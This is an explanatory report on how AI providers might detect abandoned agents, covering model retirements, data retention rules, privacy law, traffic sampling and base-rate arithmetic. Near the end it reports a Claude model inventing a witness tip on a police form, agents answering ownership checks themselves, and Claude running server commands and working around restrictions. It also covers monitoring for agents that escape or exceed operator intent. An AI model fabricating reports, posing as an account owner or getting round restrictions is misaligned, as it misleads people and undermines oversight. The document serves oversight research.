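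Even with redirection, if an agent still requests Gemini 2.5 Flash in March 2027, Google can see that nobody has changed the model name in the agent's settings. But redirection gives the operator much less reason to change it, so an old name is weaker evidence of neglect than a month of failed requests would have been.

Customers can also avoid naming a specific version. Google offers names ending in "latest", which it points at newer models from time to time. Claude's shorter names, which omit the date, don't switch to newer models. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5, it retired both the dated and undated names, so agents using either one needed an update.

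Large companies that use a gateway may set the model there for all of their agents, which can also hide neglect. One engineer can then move 200 agents to a new model in an afternoon, including agents whose owners left years ago. The provider would see 200 successful updates. From these it could infer that someone maintains the gateway, which helps if it needs to reach a person, but not that anyone looks after a particular agent.

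Agents may increasingly be able to make the repair themselves. OpenAI's list of models includes an optional shutdown date that software can read, and its coding agent Codex has a skill that can migrate a project to the recommended replacement. Someone could already give a scheduled agent access to its own settings and tell it to check for retirements every week. None of the cases documented here involve an abandoned agent that kept itself running this way.

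Changing the model's name does not always fix the errors. Recent Claude models reject requests that set certain older parameters, such as a non-default "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. A script that only replaced "Sonnet 4.5" with "Sonnet 5.5" could therefore start getting 400 errors, which mean that the request is invalid, instead of 404 errors. If the analyst sees a 404, then a 400, then a successful request without the temperature setting, something has diagnosed the problem. A few years ago that would almost certainly have been a developer, but now it could be a coding agent, and the requests may look the same.

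## Staying within privacy commitments

Checking whether a person still maintains an agent often means comparing what the agent sent in January with what it sent in June. By June the provider has usually deleted the January text, as it promised its customers. For customers with a stricter arrangement called zero data retention, the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering. The provider still has other evidence, such as the age of an API key, but data-protection law may limit how it can use that evidence.

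### How long providers keep text

According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic deletes API customers' prompts and outputs within 30 days. If its safety classifiers flag a conversation for breaking its usage policy, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. By default, it retains conversation content only for its most capable models, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, so an analyst may not find even last week's text.

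OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Some features store text for longer, such as saved conversations, which stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. As of February 2026, Google kept prompts, accompanying context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

None of the three trains its models on paying API customers' text unless the customer agrees, and all three restrict which employees can read it. At Google, authorised employees may look at prompts and outputs that automated systems have flagged. Google Cloud by default exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review when they use a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits. An analyst whose only reason was to check whether a shop had closed would probably not be allowed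 to read its agent's conversations.

Even full access to 30 days of text would not be enough for most maintenance checks. If operators visibly change an agent at random times, once every four months on average, about 78% of maintained agents would show no change in a 30-day window. In Google's 55-day window, about 64% would show none.

### Zero data retention and the changes of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both require customers to get approval for zero data retention. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, and OpenAI sets additional requirements. Google instead tells Gemini API customers which settings to change and which features to avoid.

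Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged conversations, and it keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse. Zero data retention also doesn't cover some features, because they can't work without storage. If a customer with zero data retention runs an agent on Anthropic's Managed Agents service, the transcripts remain until the customer deletes them, which an operator who has abandoned the agent presumably won't do.

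On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero data retention with other models. Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden prompt. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November.

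The rule also provides a little evidence about maintenance. An organisation with zero data retention normally has to change a workspace's setting and accept new terms in the console before it can use Fable 5.2 there. If an agent moves from an older model to Fable 5.2 just after that, someone was probably working on the agent that day.

Many companies disliked the change. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that it led Microsoft to restrict internal use and kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects information about people rather than trade secrets, and it allows storage for a legitimate purpose and a limited time, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too broad.

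OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with systems that look for patterns across requests while leaving the text under the customer's control. OpenAI announced its version on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software examines related requests together, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of any problem it finds. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share any text.

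Anthropic's version followed on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that analyses a rolling window of traffic, which customers can choose to store in their own cloud accounts. The software looks for serious misuse, including signs of a stolen API key, and sends any warning directly to the customer. That suits a bank with a security team, but the warning will go unread if no human remains behind the agent.

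Willing's headline overstates what Anthropic did. The 30-day rule still applies by default, and only eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention while they wait for the new system. On AWS, this option covers Fable 5 and 5.1 for internal use until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, apparently a copy of AWS's announcement.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first tell the customer in writing, and may then keep and read any text that its classifiers flag.

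When a cloud company serves the model, its terms usually govern what happens to the text. Anthropic therefore doesn't receive the text on Amazon Bedrock, but it is less clear whether it can get the text from Google's managed version of Claude. Google Cloud says it retains data for up to 30 days for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it has told customers that they must share this data with Anthropic. But Anthropic currently says on its website that the retained text stays inside Google's environment. The companies may have changed the arrangement without updating every page, so an analyst at Anthropic would need to check the contract before assuming the text is available.

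### What each signal requires

Some of the signals in the earlier sections require months of stored text, while others require only a date in an account record. A few require the text only while the provider is answering the request.

| Signal | Data needed | Under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Turn structure, such as who wrote the latest instruction | Text, read once in passing | Available only if the provider may run the check and keep its verdict |
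| Repetition, such as the same failed login for a month | Stored text, or a stored fingerprint of it | Lost, unless the provider may keep fingerprints |
| Timing of requests | Metadata | Survives for each key, but often not for each agent |
| Age of the API key | Account records | Survives |
| Sign-ins and changes of members | Account records | Survives |
| Payment | Billing records | Survives |
| Response to a model's retirement | Metadata: the model's name and the error code | Survives |

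We infer what "survives" here from how the companies define their promises. Anthropic's arrangement covers prompts and responses. OpenAI's covers "customer content", which it distinguishes from "system data" such as account details, usage statistics and billing information. The terms set no retention period for ordinary request logs. Willing advises companies to ask whether a provider keeps logs, metadata and telemetry under zero retention, which suggests that customers can't assume the answer.

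Timing is much less useful once the text of the requests is gone, because the analyst can no longer use the text to match requests with each other. If several agents share a key, their request times may be jumbled together in a single series.

Zero data retention hides some failures from the provider but not others. When the password for an agent's inbox expires, the email server's error message reaches the model as text, which the provider discards after answering, so a month of failed logins could go unnoticed. If the agent requests a retired model, the provider itself returns a 404 error and can record it without storing any of the conversation, so it would notice if these errors continued for a month.

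A provider could keep some evidence of repetition by storing a hash of each system prompt, which is a short code calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and a changed text almost certainly gives a different one. The provider could then see that an agent's instructions had not changed since March without storing them.

The provider would have to decide in advance which details, such as today's date, don't matter, and remove them before calculating the hash. The provider also can't tell from a hash whether an unchanged prompt has become outdated.

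Anthropic already stores some technical data temporarily, even under zero data retention. One optional feature briefly keeps hashes and estimated token counts so that a customer can compare one request with the next. Another caches the customer's specified output format for up to 24 hours after its last use, so an agent that uses the feature every half hour would keep renewing the cache, perhaps for years. But Anthropic keeps this data to make particular features work, and permanently storing a hash of every system prompt would be a new kind of retention.

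Checks that read text without storing it raise a similar problem. Safety classifiers already examine requests from customers with zero data retention, so a provider could technically add one that checks whether a person wrote the latest instruction, then discard the text and store the result with the account number. However, Anthropic tells customers that it keeps classifier results to enforce its usage policy. An agent without a person behind it doesn't necessarily break that policy, so the stated purpose may not cover storing this result.

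### Estimating how many agents are unattended

A provider can study its traffic without showing anyone an individual conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this, now called Anthropic Insights. Suppose Anthropic used it to estimate how many agents work without anyone steering them, and one of those agents belonged to Fern & Daughter, a shop that has closed.

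1. The system takes a sample of conversations. For each one, Claude answers fixed questions, such as what the agent is doing and whether a person is directing it. It must leave out private details, so the shop's agent becomes "sorts returns emails for a retailer; no person directing".
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups descriptions with similar numbers. The shop's agent joins other agents that handle returns.
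3. The system drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A second model names and summarises each remaining group, again without private details. Another check removes any summary that still contains them.
5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories. The analyst sees a group called something like "Process retail returns by email", its size, and the share of conversations in which Claude found no person directing the agent.

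The 2024 system cost about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. It recovered the right topic for 94% of a set of artificial conversations, but that test didn't cover who controls an agent.

Anthropic's first published results excluded business and API customers, but its February 2026 study of tool calls included API traffic. In June, Anthropic described a switch to continuous sampling. It now samples some conversations every day instead of taking all its data from a single week, and it publishes API results for each month. This should help capture agents that run rarely, because a seven-day sample would miss about three-quarters of the agents that run once a month, while a month of daily sampling at least gives each of them a chance to appear.

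The analyst still couldn't use the results to find Fern & Daughter. If the returns group contained 400 customers and 15% of them had an agent with no sign of a person, the closed shop would be one of about 60. If only three customers had an agent like the shop's, the system would drop the group, and the analyst might never learn that such agents exist. Anthropic acknowledged in the February study that tasks done by only a few customers would not appear.

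This rule could bias an estimate as well as protect customers. The groups would leave out unusual agents, which may well include those that someone built for one odd purpose and forgot. The analyst could reduce the problem by counting the answers to one multiple-choice question across the whole sample, without dividing the conversations by topic.

Counting conversations instead of agents would cause a larger error. If 90 maintained agents each run once a day and 10 abandoned ones each run every half hour, the abandoned ones make up 10% of agents but produce 480 of the 570 daily conversations, or 84%. To estimate the share of agents, Anthropic would have to limit how much each one contributes. It did something like this when it linked a survey to people's use of Claude, sampling no more than 20 sessions per person. With API traffic, it could set a limit for each key, though several agents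 may share a key.

Even a well-weighted sample would describe unattended agents better than abandoned ones. To recognise abandoned agents, the system would have to follow the same accounts for months and record whether anyone repaired their agents. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic argues that combining several studies is unlikely to expose anyone because each study draws a new sample from its own period. It would reconsider this if it began following the same sample over time. Drawing new samples protects customers, but it also removes much of the evidence about whether anyone still maintains an agent.

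The minimum group size is also likely to rise. Outside testers at Imperial College London couldn't identify any user from the results Anthropic planned to publish, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now intends to require many more users per group. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes how much reassurance the test offers, since its experiments on a copy of the system show that such summaries can leak private information.

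Anthropic applies different rules when it investigates misuse. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety investigations don't use the minimum group sizes and can link results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff may see them. In 2024, these investigations covered some API traffic, but not customers with zero data retention. Anthropic could therefore use the same software to find one abandoned account. The main barrier is the company's rules about who may run such a search and why.

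### Whether metadata checks are modest

A supporter of checking for abandoned agents could reasonably argue that metadata checks add very little to the monitoring providers already do. Providers record when requests arrive so that they can bill for them, and they look for stolen cards and keys. They could use the same records to find accounts with 30 days of errors and no sign-in for a year, without reading anyone's prompts.

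This argument is convincing for some checks. If Anthropic sent another email after its usual retirement notice and a week of 404 errors, it would be using the same records for nearly the same purpose, and most customers would probably be glad to know their agent had stopped working.

The comparison with fraud investigation is less convincing for a system that scores every account. Fraud investigations usually start because something seems wrong, whereas a search for abandoned agents would have to examine customers who had done nothing suspicious. The GDPR's introductory text describes fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but that doesn't automatically cover checking whether customers are paying attention. A provider in Europe would have to justify its own purpose and weigh it against the interests of the people in the records.

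Critics can also object that metadata identifies people, and much of it does. Anthropic has used request metadata to trace accounts to named researchers, and the GDPR counts online identifiers as personal data when they relate to an identifiable person. If a freelance designer has one API key, the record of when it was used reveals the designer's activity.

The strength of the privacy objection depends on the signal. A count of errors on a large bank's API key reveals little about anyone who works there, while a sign-in log may contain an employee's email address and location. The provider could count the errors first and look up a name only when it was ready to contact someone. Europe's privacy rules would still apply to a record that the provider could link back to a person, but fewer of the provider's employees would see whose it was.

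Timing checks are the most open to the objection that the provider is monitoring customers' staff. Suppose a four-person firm has one developer, who approves a coding agent's riskier actions. The provider could tell from the pauses before approvals when the developer starts work, eats lunch and goes on holiday. If it told the firm's owner that nobody had reviewed the agent since Tuesday, it would in effect be reporting on an employee. The customers who helped design Anthropic's new safeguards had a related concern. Many wanted monitoring, but with their own staff reviewing the results.

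To judge whether an agent has been abandoned, the provider could store only the month of the last sign of maintenance, such as "October 2026", and discard the exact times. That would be enough to find accounts that nobody had touched for a year, and it would reveal almost nothing about anyone's working day. However, it would rule out close study of approval pauses, which is among the better ways to tell whether a person is reading an agent's reports.

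The remaining dispute is about reusing personal data. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the old and new purposes are linked, what people would expect, how the new use could affect them, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards exist.

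The provider's role under the GDPR matters even more for the text of requests. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company is the processor. A processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. If it chooses its own purposes for the data, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use, with a controller's duties.

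Suppose a hotel's agent answers emails from guests, which contain names, dates and perhaps medical needs. An Anthropic analyst could read them to find out whether the hotel had closed only if the hotel's contract allowed it or Anthropic had its own legal basis. Some providers have promised more than the law requires. Google states that it uses its Gemini abuse logs solely to enforce its policies. Under that promise, Google would have no reason to look at an abandoned agent that keeps answering guests without breaking those policies.

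Providers have more freedom to use account and billing records, because they usually decide why they keep them and so act as the data controller. OpenAI describes its system data as information used "to manage and operate the services". Emailing a customer to ask whether anyone still looks after an agent fits that description fairly well, and the worst likely result is an unnecessary message. Closing the account because nobody has signed in for a year would be much harder to justify, since the records could be wrong and the customer could lose a working service.

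Providers could avoid much of this argument by stating in their terms that they will use account records to check for abandoned agents, and by letting customers name someone to contact. This would work best for new customers. The operators of agents that are already abandoned are unlikely to read a notice of the new terms, so the provider would have to decide whether the old terms allow these checks.

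## Telling abandoned agents from legitimate automation

A search for abandoned agents will mostly find agents working as their operators intended. Many companies buy API access so that software can do a job without anyone watching, and an analyst has to know how common this is before treating the absence of a person as strong evidence of abandonment.

### The automated share of API traffic

The most widely quoted figures come from Anthropic's Economic Index. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of its API followed an automated pattern, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. In the January 2026 edition, which covered a week in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) put the API share at three-quarters. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) wrote that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" by February, but the main text gave neither a percentage nor a cause.

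The apparent increase in human supervision of API software over the winter probably came from a change in the mix of traffic, not from people suddenly returning to supervise it. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API sample by February. Developers often refine their work with it over several prompts, which would count as collaboration. Claude Code also splits a coding job into many small requests, so one developer's afternoon of work can account for many of the sampled requests.

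PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. Such a shift may have contributed, since Anthropic has found that different Claude models classify conversations differently, though it describes the effect as modest. Sales outreach (such as researching prospects and drafting cold emails) and financial market monitoring, which often run without a person, at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February. Automated business processes may therefore have grown even as their share of the traffic fell.

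The figures are also getting old, since the latest published percentage describes traffic from November 2025. The June edition repeats the definition of automation but gives no new API share in its main text, and Anthropic lists 26 June as the index's last update.

A human may be present even when a record is classified as "automated". Claude sorts each record into one of five patterns. Two count as automation: "directive", where the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loop", where the user automates a task and gives feedback as needed. The other three (learning, iterating on a task and asking for a check of one's own work) count as augmentation. Anthropic's example of high automation is "Translate this paragraph into French", but a person might type that and wait for the answer. A script that runs at midnight and submits every new contract for comments could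 count as augmentation even with no one present.

Three-quarters of API records were automated in November, while in Anthropic's February study, Claude judged that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop. Both can be true because the first figure describes how people divide the work with Claude, and the second describes whether anyone seems to be involved.

Each API record in the January edition is also a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If a developer corrects Claude ten minutes later, the record won't include the correction. The figures are shares of requests, so an analyst can't use them to work out how many accounts run without people. But they show that handing Claude a whole task is normal on the API, where 64% of records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai.

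Even people at their desks may not read what their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That figure excludes fully autonomous agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead.

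Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. An agent that has been waiting for hours may well belong to someone who is busy with other agents.

### An invoice pipeline

An agent that runs without anyone present is easy to set up. OpenClaw has a heartbeat, Anthropic's Managed Agents can run on schedules, and most servers include a scheduler that can run any script at a given time. Many of the resulting jobs are routine. In Anthropic's November sample of a million API records, sorting emails into set categories accounted for 0.23% and drafting replies to business emails for 0.28%.

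Suppose a plumbing wholesaler receives about 60 invoices a day by email. At 2 a.m., a script on a rented server collects the new ones and sends each to a model with the same system prompt, which asks for eleven fields, such as the supplier's number, the due date and the total. The script then checks that the line items add up to the total and that the supplier is on the company's list. Invoices that pass go into Friday's payment run. The rest, usually about six, go into a queue in the accounting software, and a clerk corrects them in the morning.

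The provider sees very little of this:

| What the provider sees | What happens at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Requests that start at 2 a.m. every night | The server has nothing else to do then |
| The same system prompt for 14 months | The company still needs the same eleven fields |
| No text from staff | Maureen makes corrections in the accounting software |
| No sign-in for a year | The finance manager checks the cost on the card statement |
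| No change after a wrong answer | The script catches most errors, and Maureen catches the rest |

A person checks this agent's doubtful results every working day, which makes it one of the better-supervised agents in the examples so far, even though its traffic looks like an abandoned agent's. If the wholesaler closed, the provider would first notice fewer invoices as suppliers gradually stopped sending them, but it would also see fewer if the wholesaler lost its biggest supplier.

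### A million accounts

This example uses invented numbers to show how many of the suspected accounts would be running legitimate automation. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, each with one agent, and 1,000 of the agents are abandoned. The base rate, or the share of all accounts with an abandoned agent, is then 0.1%.

The provider first runs a traffic test, based on the text and timing of requests. It catches 90% of the abandoned agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The provider then runs a maintenance test, which checks for signs such as new instructions and recent sign-ins. Of the agents that reach this test, it flags 80% of the abandoned ones and 4% of the others. Finally, the provider emails the remaining customers and asks them to reply. It gets no reply for 95% of the abandoned agents and 5% of the maintained ones.

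| After this test | Abandoned agents flagged | Other agents flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 | 1.8% |
| Maintenance | 720 | 1,998 | 2,718 | 26% |
| Unanswered request | 684 | about 100 | about 784 | 87% |

More than 98% of the traffic test's flags are wrong. It wrongly flags only 5% of ordinary accounts, but there are 999 ordinary accounts for every abandoned one.

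The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result. An abandoned agent is 18 times as likely as another agent to fail the traffic test (90% divided by 5%), 20 times as likely to fail the maintenance test and 19 times as likely to leave the request unanswered. Multiplying these gives 6,840. The odds of abandonment start at 1 to 999, so for an agent that fails all three tests they are 6,840 to 999, or nearly 7 to 1.

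The final list also misses 316 of the 1,000 abandoned agents. Each extra test raises the share of listed agents that are abandoned, but also removes some abandoned agents from the list.

### Tests that make the same mistakes

Multiplying the tests' error rates works only if their errors are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. The wholesaler's pipeline fails the traffic test because it does the same simple job every night. It fails the maintenance test for the same reason, since a simple job rarely needs changes. The provider's email may then go to a shared inbox that nobody has opened since the pipeline was set up, because nothing has gone wrong.

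Suppose the maintenance test still wrongly flags 4% of all maintained agents, but half of those mistakes fall on the 49,950 maintained agents that the traffic test has already flagged. The maintenance test would then wrongly flag 19,980 of them, or 40%. Only 3.5% of the 20,700 agents on the combined list would be abandoned. If 20% of the quiet but legitimate operators also ignored the email, about 4,000 of their agents would stay on the final list alongside the 684 abandoned ones. About 15% of the flags would be correct instead of 87%, even though no test had become less accurate across all the provider's customers.

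The assumed 4% is optimistic. If the test relied on a year without changes, and operators made one every two years on average, it would wrongly flag about 61% of maintained agents. About 31,200 agents would be left after the second test, and 2.3% of them would be abandoned. Even if the emails worked as well as in the first calculation, only 31% of the agents remaining at the end would be abandoned.

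Combining tests is more useful when they fail for different reasons. A month of 404 errors from a retired model and a bounced email to the account's owner work fairly well together, because a simple, stable pipeline wouldn't normally produce either. Regular timing and an unchanged prompt work poorly together, because the same pipeline can produce both.

### The unknown base rate

The result depends heavily on the share of accounts that are abandoned, which no provider appears to have published. The next table uses the three original tests, treated as independent, and changes only the number of abandoned agents.

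| Abandoned agents per million accounts | Correct after traffic test | Correct after maintenance test | Correct after unanswered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 26% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 78% | 99% |

The base rates in the first two rows differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but most accounts on the final list are legitimate in one row and abandoned in the other.

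Estimating the base rate of abandoned accounts by sampling would take a lot of work. If 0.1% of accounts are abandoned, a random sample of 2,000 would contain two on average and would have about a 14% chance of containing none. The analyst would also have to determine whether each account in the sample was abandoned, including those whose owners never reply.

The share of working agents that are abandoned probably changes over time as well. It should fall just after a model is retired, because the retirement stops many neglected agents at once. Company reorganisations could raise it, because an agent can lose the one person who knew how it worked each time roles change. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI.

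The analyst can estimate how accurate the final list is without knowing the base rate. The provider could pick 200 of the 784 accounts at random and try hard to reach their owners, by telephone or through the company's website. If 60 turned out to have an operator, the list would be about 70% correct. This would take someone a few weeks, but it would test the whole procedure on real customers and could reveal mistakes that the tests share.

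The provider could also start with a group in which abandonment is common. Suppose 30% of the agents that have kept requesting a retired model for a month are abandoned. Of 1,000 such agents, 285 of the 300 abandoned ones and 35 of the other 700 would leave the provider's email unanswered, so 89% of the accounts that didn't reply would be abandoned. One email would then do as well as three tests did on the whole customer base. The 30% is a guess, but a provider could check it against its own records after the next retirement.

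Anthropic has already had to search for something far rarer, cases in which Claude reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It found four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If an automatic check had wrongly flagged one transcript in a million, it would have raised 481 false alarms. Anthropic could follow up alarms like these because its own tests had produced the transcripts, but a provider that investigated its customers at the same rate would read many innocent people's text.

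### From a notice to a suspension

A provider has options between ignoring an account and closing it. The analyst can be less certain when an action is less disruptive and easier to reverse.

An action is worthwhile when the probability that an agent is abandoned exceeds *H* / (*H* + *B*), where *H* is the harm of taking the action against a maintained agent and *B* is the benefit of taking it against an abandoned one. If wrongly suspending a working pipeline does ten times as much harm as suspending an abandoned agent does good, the provider should be at least 91% sure that an agent is abandoned before suspending it. The 87% in the first calculation is not enough. If an unnecessary email does a twentieth as much harm as a useful one does good, about 5% is enough, so the maintenance test's 26% would justify an email but the traffic test's 1.8% would not.

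| Step | Reasonable grounds | Cost to a legitimate operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A long run of failures, or a year without any sign of maintenance | One email |
| Request to confirm | The problem continues after the notice | A minute or two |
| Lower limits | Several requests, sent to different contacts, get no answer | Slower work, and perhaps a missed deadline |
| Suspension | Still no answer after the limits take effect, and the agent is failing or doing harm | The work stops until someone restores it |

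A notice should describe what the provider has seen, such as "Your agent has requested a retired model 1,440 times since 30 November." This helps the operator even if the provider is wrong to suspect that the agent is abandoned. The notice doesn't require a reply, so silence is weak evidence of abandonment. The provider should check whether the errors stop.

A request to confirm is different because the customer is expected to answer, so a missing answer is evidence of abandonment. The evidence is still weak if the provider has only written to one address. Suppose the provider phones the 784 customers left in the first calculation and reaches the operators of 80 of the 100 maintained agents. That leaves 704 accounts, of which 97% are abandoned, above the 91% threshold.

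Lowering an account's limits is useful mainly because it may prompt someone to complain. This would work fairly well for the wholesaler's pipeline. If the limit spread the 60 invoices over eight hours, the job would finish at 10 a.m., and Maureen would notice that her queue was empty after breakfast. But an agent that sends one request every half hour would never reach most limits. The provider could instead announce a short interruption and return errors for an hour on a Tuesday morning, which software companies call a brownout. Some operators who ignore emails would notice the errors, but others would not, because their software tries again an hour later.

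AWS already goes as far as suspending customers who don't answer questions about suspected abuse on Bedrock. In those cases, it has some reason to think the account is doing harm. A provider has much less reason to hurry when an account is merely quiet, so it can wait through a holiday or a month-end.

Providers will suspend some accounts by mistake, as Anthropic did when its abuse filters banned some legitimate accounts that had used outside harnesses. The provider can limit the damage by keeping the account's settings and stored files, returning an error that explains the suspension, and restoring access as soon as a person signs in. It should also avoid suspending accounts on Friday evenings. The wholesaler's script might handle the errors by sending all 60 invoices to Maureen's queue, leaving her to work through them on Monday. A less careful script might drop the invoices, and the company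 wouldn't find out until its suppliers stopped delivering.

Suspending an abandoned agent may do the most harm to people who have no relationship with the provider. Suppose a volunteer builds an agent that texts passengers a rural bus company's cancellation notices, and then dies. The provider keeps charging the small bill to a friend's card. Nobody maintains the agent or would answer an email about it, so it is abandoned. But if the provider suspends it in January, passengers will wait in the cold for cancelled buses.

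Abandonment alone therefore does not justify suspending an agent. The bus agent would be better left running until it fails or somebody takes it over. Perhaps the provider could add a line to its messages saying that no one is checking them, if the provider's terms allow it. The closed shop's agent is different because it still promises customers refunds that they will never receive. To tell the two apart, the provider has to look at what each agent does, which its privacy commitments may prevent.

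Leaving an abandoned agent running is also risky, because nobody will notice if a thief takes its key or someone hides malicious instructions in the emails it reads. If the provider sees signs of an attack, it should use its ordinary abuse process, which doesn't require knowing whether the operator still exists.

### Replies from an agent

The calculation assumes that a reply comes from a person, but many agents can read and answer email. The closed shop's agent was set up to answer every message in its inbox. If the account uses the same email address, the agent may answer "Please reply to confirm that someone is responsible for this account" by confirming that someone is.

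Suppose this happens with one in five of the abandoned agents that reach the last test. The share that leave the request unanswered falls from 95% to 76%, so about 547 stay on the final list instead of 684. Although the list is still 85% correct, the provider has now cleared 173 abandoned agents instead of 36. It may not check them again for a year, because it has recorded that a person replied.

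A web form would not necessarily solve the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic was testing whether Claude Haiku 4.5 could make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene and submitted the form, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. An agent that will pose as a witness on a police form could presumably tick a box saying it is the account's owner.

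The provider can ask for a sign-in with a fingerprint or a security key, which agents are less likely to have. A phone call to a named person would also work in many cases, though voice agents can answer phones. These checks take up more of legitimate operators' time, so it would be sensible to use them only as the last step before a suspension.

If an agent uses the provider's own models, the provider could check whether the agent is answering emails by putting a unique code in each email and watching for it in incoming requests. If the code appeared in a request from the same account a few seconds after the email arrived, and a reply followed a minute later, the agent probably wrote the reply. This check requires software to scan the text of requests as they arrive, which some customers' terms may not allow for this purpose. The code alone would not prove that an agent wrote the reply,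 because many people now let an agent sort their mail before they answer it themselves.

### Whether providers are the right place to look

Researchers disagree about how much any observer can learn from the traffic of AI systems. In a June 2026 interview study, Bollinger and colleagues rate network traffic to inference providers as highly valuable for detection and moderately feasible to monitor. Their interviewees had more confidence in monitoring this traffic than in any other method. The researchers also note that the companies with access to the most revealing traces, such as cloud providers and API vendors, are not the ones currently monitoring for risks from AI, and they recommend formal arrangements for sharing data.

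Their argument is mainly about where an AI outside human control would have to leave traces. They describe two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an agent that an institution deployed legitimately goes beyond what its operators intended. They consider the second the nearer-term concern because it needs no new abilities. In both scenarios the agent does something it wasn't supposed to do, whereas an abandoned agent may do exactly what its operator asked for years.

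The interviewed experts found two behavioural signs most useful: output far too thorough for the task and sophisticated methods applied to trivial goals. The wholesaler's pipeline shows neither sign today, and still wouldn't if the wholesaler closed tomorrow. The study's advice for cases where oversight has gradually weakened fits abandonment better. It argues that monitors should look at how people responded to the agent, not at what the agent did. A provider can see some of those responses, such as a repaired login, but most happen on the customer's side.

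The objection that trying to tell agents from humans is futile is persuasive for individual requests. It is less so for the narrower question of whether an operator exists, which the provider can investigate by changing something or by asking. A capable agent can imitate a person, including their timing, as the study's experts warned. People also increasingly act through agents, so even a correct answer may not be useful. When an agent sends an email that its owner dictated, it is hard to say whether the email came from a human. Nearly all API traffic comes from software anyway.

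A third approach is anomaly detection, in which software learns what is normal for a system and flags anything unusual. The study presents this as the practical way to combine its behavioural signs. The method has a poor reputation among security teams, who often receive more false alarms than they can investigate. The base-rate calculation explains much of this, since real attacks are rare and most unusual events are harmless.

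Anomaly detection is also poorly suited to finding abandoned agents, because an agent that nobody touches may be the most predictable one the provider serves. Software that compares each account with its own past will tend to flag the agent whose operator has just rewritten the prompt, moved it to a new model and changed its schedule. An analyst could instead treat such changes as evidence that someone maintains the agent. But the agents without anomalies would still include legitimate ones, such as the wholesaler's pipeline and thousands like it.

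Nobody can yet compare these approaches on real cases. Bollinger and colleagues write that there are no confirmed incidents of lost control, and there seems to be no published set of confirmed abandoned agents.

### Seventy-two days

A provider can also have all the evidence it needs and not notice. Claude submitted the false tip to the Philadelphia police at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic found it in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the incident alongside cases in which Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee.

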